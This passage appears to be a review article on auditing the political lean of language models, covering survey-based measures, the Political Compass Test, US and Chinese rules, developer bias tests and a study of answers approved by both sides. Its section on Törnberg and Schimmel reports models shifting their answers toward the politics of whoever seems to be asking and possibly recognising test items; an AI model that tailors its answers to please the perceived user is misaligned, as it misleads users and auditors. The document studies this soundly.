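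The largest possible distance with four options is 3, so Santurkar and colleagues would divide the distances by 3, giving 0.27 and 0.40. They then subtract the result from 1 and average over all the questions, so that a score of 1 means a perfect match. If everyone in a group strongly opposed ID checks, a cruder measure that ignored the order of the options would rate a model that somewhat opposed them as no closer to the group than a model that strongly favoured them.

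The distance also depends on how much the model's answers vary, as a few other ways of answering the same question show (distances are given before dividing by 3).

| The model's answers | Distance from Democrats | Distance from Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Always option 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Always option 3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Options 2 and 3, half the time each | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| All four options equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 |

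A model that always gives the same answer to this question has to be closer to one party than to the other. A model that answers at random is closer to both parties than any of the other models, because people within each party disagree with one another and random answers reproduce some of that disagreement.

### OpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues applied this method to 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls, a dataset they called OpinionQA. They compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public as a whole and with 60 demographic groups. The models are long obsolete, but later audits have reused the questions and the distance measure.

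All 60 groups gave answers closer to the general public's than any model did. On most topics, the models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Models that had only learned to predict text were closest to moderates and people with low incomes. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closest to people who were liberal, well educated and well paid.

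A model can be "closest to liberals" and still match them less well than another model does. OpenAI's davinci, which had no feedback training, scored 0.774 for similarity to liberals and 0.773 for similarity to conservatives. The feedback-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 and 0.683, so it was further from both groups, though it was closer to liberals than to conservatives. Much of its distance probably came from a lack of variety in its answers, since it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, which Santurkar and colleagues compare to a caricature of a liberal.

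Davinci's even scores may not indicate balance either. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites research in which models without feedback training changed their answers so much with the wording of the questions that a survey could not establish their bias.

The lean also varied by topic, and even text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on religion. When Santurkar and colleagues told the models to answer as a member of a particular group, most gave answers somewhat closer to that group's, but the models still matched some groups better than others.

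### How much the wording matters

The Political Compass Test has been even more popular with auditors. It has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four responses from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Weighted sums of the responses give two scores from −10 to +10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

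*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann et al., 2024) found 12 papers that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of them used prompts designed to make the model pick an option. When the researchers left that instruction out, three of the four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they tested never picked an option, and the fourth did so once. They also read 100 of the responses that didn't count as valid answers, drawn from ten models, and found that 63% gave arguments for both sides. Forcing a choice therefore excludes the kind of answer most likely to satisfy opposing communities, and measures what the model does when it can't give one.

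Small changes in wording also moved the results. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion of the propositions instead of asking how it "perceives" them, its position moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart for the 2020 election. GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every wording, so the direction of their lean was much more stable than its size.

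The researchers then had the two models write blog posts and opinion pieces about the same propositions. On roughly a third of the propositions, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed in the longer text. No proposition showed the opposite change. On economic questions, most of the changes were from a left-wing answer to a right-wing one. Röttger and colleagues concluded that auditors should limit their claims to how a model behaves in a particular setting and avoid global claims about its values.

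Newer models have the same problem to some extent. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other details. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but their scores shifted with the language, the phrasing of the instructions and the way the options were labelled.

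The test's owners don't publish the scoring formula, so Debevc and colleagues reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers. Only 18 propositions affect the economic score, while 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. Switching from one extreme response to the other on a single economic proposition moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average. Changing two or three of these answers can therefore move a model's economic position noticeably.

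### Who seems to be asking

*Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) warns that a model may recognise a multiple-choice question about politics as a test item. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) examined whether models also adjust their answers to the person they think is testing them.

In April 2026, researchers gave six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from a Pew quiz on political types, and 1,540 questions from the polls that OpinionQA draws on. They then repeated both quizzes and the 500 poll questions on which the parties differed most, adding a sentence about who was asking. The experiment produced 30,990 responses.

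All six models leaned left on all three sets of questions when the prompt didn't mention the user's politics. The researchers then added the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share of the 500 questions on which a model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and all six models ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. Five of the six also moved to the right of centre on the Political Compass Test. The matching sentence for a progressive Democrat had a much smaller effect.

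| Who is asking | Questions on which the model is closer to Democrats | How often models say the asker wants the Democrats' answer |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 70–77% | 75% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

Törnberg and Schimmel calculated that the shift toward Republicans was 8.0 times as large as the shift toward Democrats (0.081 against 0.010 on the scaled Wasserstein distance). The exact ratio isn't very meaningful, because the smaller number is so close to zero. A statistical model based only on distance from Democrats gave a ratio of about 13. When the researchers averaged four runs instead of using one, the leftward shift on that measure disappeared. But the rightward shift was larger in all six models, however they measured it.

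The last column of the table comes from a follow-up on the 30 most partisan questions, in which the researchers asked each model to say which option the asker wanted to hear before giving its own answer. With no information about the asker, the models named the option that Democrats favour 75% of the time and the option that Republicans favour 11% of the time. In a separate test, the researchers asked the models to describe the likely asker, and 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or other academic type. Törnberg and Schimmel interpret these results to mean that the models treat an anonymous survey question as coming from someone who expects a liberal answer. If they are right, a standard audit measures how far a model accommodates the auditor as well as any lean of its own.

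The evidence for this interpretation is only suggestive. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the models' average estimate of the likely asker's politics is 3.9, almost exactly in the middle. A model already inclined to give the Democrats' answer might also name it as the answer the asker wants, in which case the lean would explain the expectation rather than result from it. Törnberg and Schimmel themselves caution that a model's reports about its reasoning may not match what produces its answers.

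A simpler explanation for the lopsided shifts is that the models started so close to the Democrats that they had little room to get closer. In the voter ID example, a model that always picks option 2 is already as close to the Democrats as a single answer can be, but it can reduce its distance from the Republicans from 1.2 to 0.8 by switching to option 3. The shares of questions have a similar ceiling. Models that start at 70–77% can rise by at most 23 to 30 points, and the progressive cue raised them by 10 to 17. They could fall by 70 to 77 points, and the conservative cue lowered them by 28 to 62. As proportions of the available room, the two effects overlap a good deal.

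Törnberg and Schimmel accept that there is a ceiling and use it to argue against the idea that training has made models resist conservative cues. The models that started furthest left moved furthest right for the conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80), whereas models with a firm ideology should have moved least. But six models are very few for a correlation, and this one would appear almost automatically if the cue brought all the models to roughly the same position, because those that started further left would have further to move.

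The ceiling explains the small leftward shift but not the large rightward one, for which accommodation is the obvious candidate. Some of the rightward shift may also be instruction-following, since a model could read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative view. Either way, an audit that uses a single anonymous prompt is a poor guide to the answers a self-described Republican will get. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) adds that how much a model responds to a user's identity does not reliably predict how much it responds to the user's stated opinions.

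### What is left of the left lean

Törnberg and Schimmel also tested three askers with no stated politics: an ordinary American, a student with civics homework, and a retiree filling in a survey. None of them shifted the answers by more than 0.035 on average, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican on the same questions. So people who don't reveal their politics probably get answers that lean the way the audits report, at least to multiple-choice questions.

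Researchers have also found a similar lean without using multiple-choice questions. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), a Manhattan Institute report, combined political quizzes with three analyses of longer texts. Rozado checked whether models used phrases more typical of Democrats in Congress, such as "gun violence", or of Republicans, such as "illegal immigrants". He also had another model classify their policy recommendations as left, centrist or right, and rate how positively they wrote about 290 public figures. All four methods placed the chatbots left of centre on average, but each has a weakness. For example, Rozado notes that the Democrats' phrases may be more common in everyday English, and the model that classified the recommendations applied its own idea of what counts as centrist.

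The size of the lean varies with the method. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) scored which arguments eight models raised in open-ended answers, and placed all eight on the libertarian left. But the imbalance in which side the models presented first was often modest, with Grok 4 opening with the left-wing side on 52% of economic responses and GPT-4o on 61%. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which used role-play over several turns, seven of eight models leaned left, while Grok's average was slightly right of centre, though the difference was not statistically significant. These methods rely on automated scoring, and ordinary readers might judge the same answers differently.

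The Political Compass Test may itself be biased, but it isn't clear in which direction. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 propositions for which agreeing is the right-wing response and 20 for which it is the left-wing one. A model that tends to agree would therefore score further right, which makes the left-wing scores more convincing. But in Debevc and colleagues' reconstruction, a model that strongly disagreed with everything would score 4.36 points toward the authoritarian end of the social scale, which is hard to reconcile with that count.

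### Questionnaires and referendums

Even if a model leans consistently one way on a questionnaire, it might not lean that way on concrete decisions. Switzerland is a good place to check because its citizens vote on national proposals several times a year. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models the Smartvote questionnaire, which helps Swiss voters find candidates who share their views, and compared the answers with those of 184 members of the lower house of parliament. Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 referendum proposals from 2021 to 2026 and asked them to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time, leaving eight models.

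Barmettler ordered the six main parties from left to right and, for each model, calculated the correlation between a party's place in that order and the model's agreement with it. A correlation of −1 would mean that agreement fell steadily from left to right. The eight models averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums, where most of them agreed most with centre and centre-right parties. They agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums.

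Barmettler suggests that the models may be wary of change. Left-wing parties recommend a yes more often, so a model that rejects proposals once they come with specific costs will end up voting with the centre and right, whatever its ideology. This explanation fits Grok and Mistral well. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. But the other six models voted yes about half the time, so a general reluctance to approve proposals can't explain their shift.

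Memory could explain some of it, because the models' training text probably included news about many of these referendums. GPT-5.4 voted with the actual majority on 47 of the 48. Barmettler argues that remembering the results would not explain the move toward the centre parties, but it could if those parties were usually on the winning side. The models did not match the results significantly less often for referendums held after their release, but the two models for which Barmettler gives figures had only eight such votes each, so the check could easily have missed a difference.

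The two tests also differ in format. Smartvote offers four answers and a referendum offers two, which lowers overall agreement on the referendums. Barmettler argues that this can't reverse the order of the parties, but concedes that the effect of the format is hard to separate completely from a real change in behaviour. Still, within one country and one set of parties, the same models looked close to the left on one test and centrist on the other, so their Smartvote answers alone would have been a poor guide to their referendum votes.

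### Averages that hide opposite positions

A model can also get a moderate score by taking strong positions that cancel out. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, compared 31 models with members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and a sample of 60,000 voters. They told the models to pretend to be a legislator, judge or voter, then asked how they would vote or rule, or which policies they would support.

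The models' apparent politics depended on whom they were compared with. Against members of Congress, they fell between the parties on the main partisan dimension, but the typical model was more liberal than 86% of congressional Democrats on a second dimension related to civil rights. Against voters, most models resembled strong Democrats. The questions and roles also changed with the comparison group, so the differences can't be attributed to that group alone.

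A single model's positions varied by issue. Mistral Nemo was strongly liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on gun control and policing. Its average would make it look moderate, but someone who asked it about guns could form the opposite impression of its politics from someone who asked about immigration. A model's position on an issue can also influence users. In an experiment with 1,500 people, those who discussed a policy with a chatbot chosen for its strong views on that topic became about 5 percentage points more likely to take its side.

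Aldahoul and colleagues also tried to measure this inconsistency with a single number. They scored each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, and calculated the variance for each respondent. The median voter had a variance of about 0.8, and most models had less. But with only two possible scores, the variance is 1 minus the square of the average, so it can't distinguish a respondent with strong, clashing opinions from one with mild opinions who had to choose a side each time. The breakdown by issue is better evidence, because a model has to answer a whole group of gun questions conservatively to look like a strong Republican on guns.

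### What counts as the centre

All these audits measure how far a model is from some reference point, and someone still has to decide whether that point is neutral. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the term "political bias" because, they argue, it implies a departure from political neutrality, which is not well defined.

A political quiz's scoring rules determine where its zero falls. Debevc and colleagues see no reason to think that (0, 0) on the Political Compass Test is the public's average position in any country, let alone everywhere. The test has changed little since 2001, although the issues that divide people have changed. A model that answers at random will also score close to zero on average, and Debevc and colleagues think this is why their smallest models looked centrist. Moving a model's score toward zero wouldn't necessarily make its answers more balanced.

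Santurkar and colleagues warn that matching the public's opinions exactly may not be desirable, and describe OpinionQA as a probe rather than a benchmark for developers to optimise. The voter ID example illustrates the problem. If Democrats and Republicans are equally numerous, 25% of the public picks each option. A model can match that perfectly by choosing each option in a quarter of its conversations. It would have the best score in the table, but half its users would get an answer that strongly opposes or strongly favours ID checks. A model that explained the cases for and against ID checks and chose none of the options would get no score.

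Another drawback of the midpoint between the two sides is that it moves when they do. If the community at −0.4 in the earlier example came to oppose ID checks more strongly and moved to −0.8, the midpoint would move from 0 to −0.2. An auditor would then report that a model answering at 0 leans toward ID checks, even though its answer hasn't changed.

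## What do developers and governments count as neutral?

An auditor can compare a model with several reference points and let readers decide which one is neutral, but a developer has to choose a standard before training. The US government has also had a standard since July 2025 for the models it buys. Most of these standards concern the developer's intentions or how the model treats each side, because a developer can control both. None requires answers to affect opinion equally in both directions or to win equal approval from opposing groups.

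### The US government's standard

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that President Donald Trump signed that July, covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. Agencies may buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". *Truth-seeking* requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion.

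Under the second principle, developers also may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. This rule mostly requires neutrality of aim. Suppose two models argue against voter ID equally often, one because of its training text and the other because its developer wanted it to. Only the second model's developer has intentionally encoded a judgment, although users of both models get the same answers.

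The exception for judgments that users can find out about is a transparency rule, since a vendor can satisfy it by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt. A company could therefore argue that a model with a published instruction to support voter ID complies with the order, although an agency could reply that such a model isn't a nonpartisan tool.

DEI is the only ideology the order names, and it defines DEI to include the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism. People who regard these concepts as ordinary social science will think the order takes a side. The Brennan Center (2025), a liberal legal institute, predicted that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. Some on the right had doubts too. Months before the order, an essay in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, called mandatory neutrality "inherently fraught"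 because neutrality has no universal definition. The essay predicted that at least half the country would be sceptical of any attempt by the administration to regulate political bias.

In memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Office of Management and Budget (OMB) director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. The memorandum requires every new contract for a language model to include terms on the two principles. It repeats the neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI".

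Agencies must ask a vendor for at least four things: an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies can also ask for the system prompt or the results of the vendor's own bias tests. Vought gives pairs of political prompts as an example of such a test, but he sets no pass mark. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract and, under the order, must then pay for removing its model.

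Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that vendors evaluate themselves. She adds that agencies have to revise existing contracts only where practicable, although most of the major developers already had contracts. Hickok's organisation belonged to a coalition that told OMB that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, was neither objective nor neutral. The coalition pointed to answers about a "white genocide" in South Africa and to others that repeated Holocaust deniers' talking points. As of March 2026, the administration had not acted on the complaint and was expanding its use of Grok.

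By October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's main purchasing agency, had softened the standard. It spent much of the year drafting a contract clause. The March draft asked contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure that their AI systems followed the principles. The stricter June draft required them to ensure it, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

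Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'* that the version that became mandatory on October 19 drops most mentions of the principles. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the government reserves the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". The procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman thought the changes reflected how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and pointed out that different people would call different things ideological. The word "unsolicited" does at least separate a model's default answers from one-sided speech that a user requests.

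The Pentagon has kept the original wording. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department told its buyers in an October 20 memo that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory. The memo came with template contract language that buyers could adapt to the risks of each purchase.

### What the developers promise

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how Claude should behave, compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people on all sides of a dispute. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral words to loaded ones, and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. It should also be able to make the best case for a position in terms that people who hold it would accept. This is mainly neutral procedure, but the last requirement partly resembles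 equal acceptance, since only people who hold the position can judge whether Claude has met it.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, told models in a 2025 edition to take an objective point of view by default and to describe the significant views on a contested question fairly. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. A model that follows a user's intent will write a one-sided case for voter ID when the user wants one, so this kind of neutrality applies mostly to default answers.

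Google makes a similar distinction in its published guidelines for Gemini. If a user asks for an opinion without giving their own, Gemini should offer a range of views. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it wanted the model to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue. It reported that the new model declined fewer than 2% of prompts on debated topics, compared with 7% for its predecessor, and that refusals favoured one side in fewer than 1% of cases.

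Musk has promised to make Grok "politically neutral". *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay in the newsletter Free Systems, contrasts this promise with hasty changes to the model that led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler". In July 2025 xAI had added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. xAI was treating neutrality as correcting a bias it believes other models and the media have. Someone who doesn't see that bias will regard the correction as a slant. Hickok notes that xAI acknowledged political bias in its technical summary for Grok 4 but did not explain in any detail what it was doing about it, and that the summary for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias".

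### China requires a political commitment

Chinese law doesn't require models to be neutral between political views. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. They do require equal treatment of people, since providers must prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex and other characteristics.

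A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 set numerical thresholds for these duties. A model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. It also had to answer at least 95% of a second set, which included questions about China's political system, beliefs and history. A model that avoided politics altogether would therefore fail the second test.

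The US and Chinese rules differ in scope as well as content. A company that dislikes the American standard can give up federal contracts and keep selling the same model to everyone else, but it must meet the Chinese standard to offer its service to the Chinese public at all. Vought's memorandum accounts for the possibility that one model is subject to both kinds of rule by letting agencies ask vendors to disclose any changes they made to comply with another government's regulations.

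### How developers test themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in autumn 2025. Both have released newer models since, so the scores are out of date, but the test designs still show what each company was trying to measure.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses paired prompts, such as a request for an essay in favour of photo ID at the polls and a request for one against it. A grading model rates whether the two answers are equally helpful, detailed and well argued. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Opus 4.1 treated the two sides even-handedly in 95% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%. Llama 4 did so in only 66%. Meta had reported that the same model almost never refused one side more than the other, but a model can agree to write both essays and still write one of them badly.

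OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of the question on each topic, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model checks the answers for five faults: presenting a political opinion as the tested model's own, covering only one side, refusing without good reason, dismissing the user's view, and amplifying the user's political language. The last fault is a form of accommodation, which paired prompts can miss. OpenAI found about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models, and more bias in answers to strongly liberal prompts than to strongly conservative ones.

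OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any political bias. That total includes answers about recipes, homework and computer code, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

Both tests use a model as the grader, so their results depend on where that model sets the neutral point. A developer that grades its model with another of its own models may well miss a lean the two share. To address this concern, Anthropic repeated the grading with other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, and found broadly similar results. This agreement makes an error specific to Claude less likely, but it doesn't rule out a lean that most language models share.

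Both tests also define the sides by American politics. Anthropic acknowledged this limit. OpenAI began with US English and said its early results suggested that bias took the same forms in other regions. Even if it does, an auditor checking for one of those forms, such as covering only one side, still needs to know what the sides are in each country.

A test that the company Vetto built for Brazil's 2026 election produced a different ranking. Simulated voters pressed each model to take a side, and Vetto scored whether the model kept its position and declined to endorse anyone. It also checked how models responded when a voter presented Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro as the only choices. Grok came first and Gemini last, although an earlier version of Gemini had come first on Anthropic's paired prompts. The two tests covered different countries and model versions, but they also measured different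 skills, since a model can write two excellent essays on request and still give in to a persistent user.

Hall (2026), in *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, argues that neither companies nor governments should judge neutrality, because companies have commercial and ideological biases and governments have a political interest in the result. He proposes independent panels of experts from both parties, whose judgments would train the grading models. This would deal with the conflicts of interest, but the experts would still have to agree on what a good answer looks like. Hall advises a company that is building such a system, so he has an interest in the matter too.

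### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 the Washington Post tested the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Arya (Vivek, 2026, *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*). The reporters asked more than two dozen questions about divisive issues and checked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

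Schaul (2026), in the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer and only right-leaning arguments once. Gemini gave both in more than 90% of its answers. Even models marketed as conservative, including Grok, used left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones on average. Wulfsohn (2026), in *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds*, puts ChatGPT's share of left-leaning answers at 80%, which is a little lower than "nearly every" suggests. Schorr (2026), in *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, stresses that every chatbot leaned left, though Gemini gave both sides far more often than ChatGPT did.

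The questions came from researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford who had asked members of the public to judge models' answers. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias. The Post's result is therefore less likely to come only from how its reporters classified arguments.

A model could pass Anthropic's paired-prompt test and fail the Post's. For example, it might write equally good essays for and against voter ID on request, but mention only the case against when someone asks whether ID checks are a good idea. The Post's question is closer to what an undecided voter would type. But the Post's method counts an answer as covering both sides whether it gives the second side a full paragraph or a single grudging sentence.

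### When the model has to pick a candidate

In October 2026 TechCrunch reported a much cruder test by the research group Convovo. The researchers asked two models whom to vote for in each of 479 races for Congress and state governor, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. They asked each question three times through the API, which lets other companies' software send prompts straight to a model. Both models could search the web.

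Excluding refusals and choices of minor candidates, Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. These figures come from *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), which uses Convovo's public data.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in total | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Answers that chose a Democrat or Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Answers that chose the model's usual party | 1,082 (Democrats) | 952 (Republicans) |
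| Usual party as a share of two-party choices | 97% | 92% |
| Usual party as a share of all answers | 75% | 66% |

Even the lower percentages show a strong pattern, and the two models lean in opposite directions. Their sources may be part of the reason. International Business Times UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) reports that Grok often cited conservative sources, while OpenAI's model relied on Wikipedia and news outlets that have content partnerships with OpenAI.

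OpenAI objected that tests through the API don't represent what people experience in ChatGPT. The evidence mostly supports this. Convovo itself found that the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 users in five states asked for voting advice in their own ChatGPT accounts in the days before the midterm elections. Only 2 of the 576 answers recommended a candidate.

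But some chatbots did recommend candidates before the midterms, according to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR. The API also matters, because a company that builds a voting guide on GPT-6.1 Sol will use the API and may not add ChatGPT's safeguards.

### Why the two kinds of test disagree

Grok looked strongly Republican in the forced-choice test, four months after the Post found that its free answers leaned left. The two tests used different questions and probably different versions of Grok, so the model may have changed. But a single version could also produce both results. A person can mention more left-leaning arguments on gun control or health care and still prefer Republican candidates, and so could a model that looks up candidates in conservative sources.

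A forced choice also exaggerates small preferences. Suppose we score a model's preference from −1 (strongly prefers the Democrat) to +1 (strongly prefers the Republican), and its scores are normally distributed across answers, with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If the model has to name someone, it names the Democrat whenever its score is below zero, which happens about 98% of the time. A second model with a mean of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3 would name the Democrat just as often, because zero is also two standard deviations above its mean. In a free answer, the first model might give the Democrat one extra sentence, while the second might write something close to a campaign leaflet. So Convovo's percentages measure how consistently each model prefers one party, but give little idea of how strongly.

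A model can also pass a forced-choice test and fail a free-answer one. If its developer trains it never to name a candidate, it will refuse to choose every time, so an auditor will find no partisan choices to count. In its free answers, it could still describe the issues in each race using one party's arguments.

Refusals depend on the set-up. In a second test, Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates with their parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT-6.1 Sol in only 43. Because Convovo made both changes at once, the test can't show whether the missing search results or the party labels made Grok so much more reluctant. Convovo added no system prompt of its own, but each request to Grok still contained about 1,240 extra tokens (small units of text) that the researchers could neither read nor remove, and these may also have influenced its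 answers.

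## Can one answer win approval from both sides?

A model can pass Anthropic's or OpenAI's test of political bias and still seem hostile to half its users, because both tests use other models as graders. Stray and colleagues propose maximum equal approval as the standard of neutrality. To see how close current models can get to it, they had more than 7,000 Americans, rather than models, rate answers on 20 divisive issues.

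### Maximum equal approval

Take one question, such as whether voters should have to show photo ID, and call its two sides group 1 and group 2. Every possible answer *y* has two approval scores, *s*₁(*y*) and *s*₂(*y*), which are the two groups' average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. One answer beats another if at least one group likes it more and neither group likes it less. The answers that nothing beats form the *Pareto frontier*, an economist's term for the options where one party can gain only at another's expense. *Maximum equal approval* is the point on that frontier where the two scores are closest:

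*y*\* = the answer on the frontier with the smallest |*s*₁(*y*) − *s*₂(*y*)|

Stray and colleagues argue that there is normally exactly one such point. Small changes in wording should change approval only slightly, so the frontier should be close to a continuous curve from the answers group 1 likes best to the answers group 2 likes best. Moving along the curve raises one group's approval and lowers the other's, so the curve can cross the line of equal scores only once.

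In practice, researchers can test only a few answers, so which one they choose as best can depend on how they measure imbalance. Suppose the only two answers on the frontier score (0.60, 0.65) and (0.72, 0.61). The first has the smaller gap, but the second has the higher minimum, 0.61 against 0.60. Stray and colleagues tried the gap, the ratio and the minimum, and the choice made little difference to which answers came out best in their data.

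### The PARETO study

The researchers chose issues on which people mainly disagree about values, including abortion, gun control, deportation and taxes on the wealthy. For each issue they used ten prompts, ranging from neutral questions to loaded ones on either side, nearly all adapted from real Reddit posts. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick gave their default answers. GPT-5.4 also wrote a case for each side, then condensed the two into a balanced answer with one paragraph of equal length for each side and a closing that didn't choose between them. Each side came first in half of these balanced answers. This produced 1,600 answers of about 150 words each.

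The 7,434 participants were recruited through the online platform Prolific. Each stated their position on four issues and read one answer about each, without knowing which model wrote it. For each answer, they rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response" and "I can trust this AI", giving 208,152 ratings. On the approval scale, 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing, and 0.75 means agreeing, but not strongly. The dataset is called PARETO.

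These are the average approval scores across all 20 issues. "Conservative side" means the people who took the more conservative position on the issue, whatever their party.

| Answers | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap | Does another row beat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | No |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 | No |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | No |
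| GPT, conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | No |
| GPT, liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | No |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 | Yes, GPT balanced |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.11 | Yes, Claude default |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | Yes, GPT balanced |

Five rows are on the frontier, and the balanced answers have by far the smallest gap among them, so they come closest to maximum equal approval. Grok's default answers have an equally small gap, but they are not on the frontier because switching to the balanced answers would raise approval by 0.08 on both sides. A developer that looked only at the gap would miss this possible improvement.

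Grok's average also obscures opposite leans on different issues. Its answers pleased liberals more on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, and pleased conservatives more on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. They reached the frontier on only one of the 20 issues. The other four models' default answers leaned liberal on average, though most pleased conservatives more on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech.

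The balanced answers came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, the default answers of GPT and Gemini on three each, and Claude's on two. These counts are rough because each type of answer received an average of only 186 approval ratings per issue, or about 93 from each side if the sides were equal in size. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of around 0.3, each side's score on a single issue has a margin of error of about 0.06, enough to change which answer came closest on some issues. The averages across all 20 issues are much more precise.

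### What balance costs

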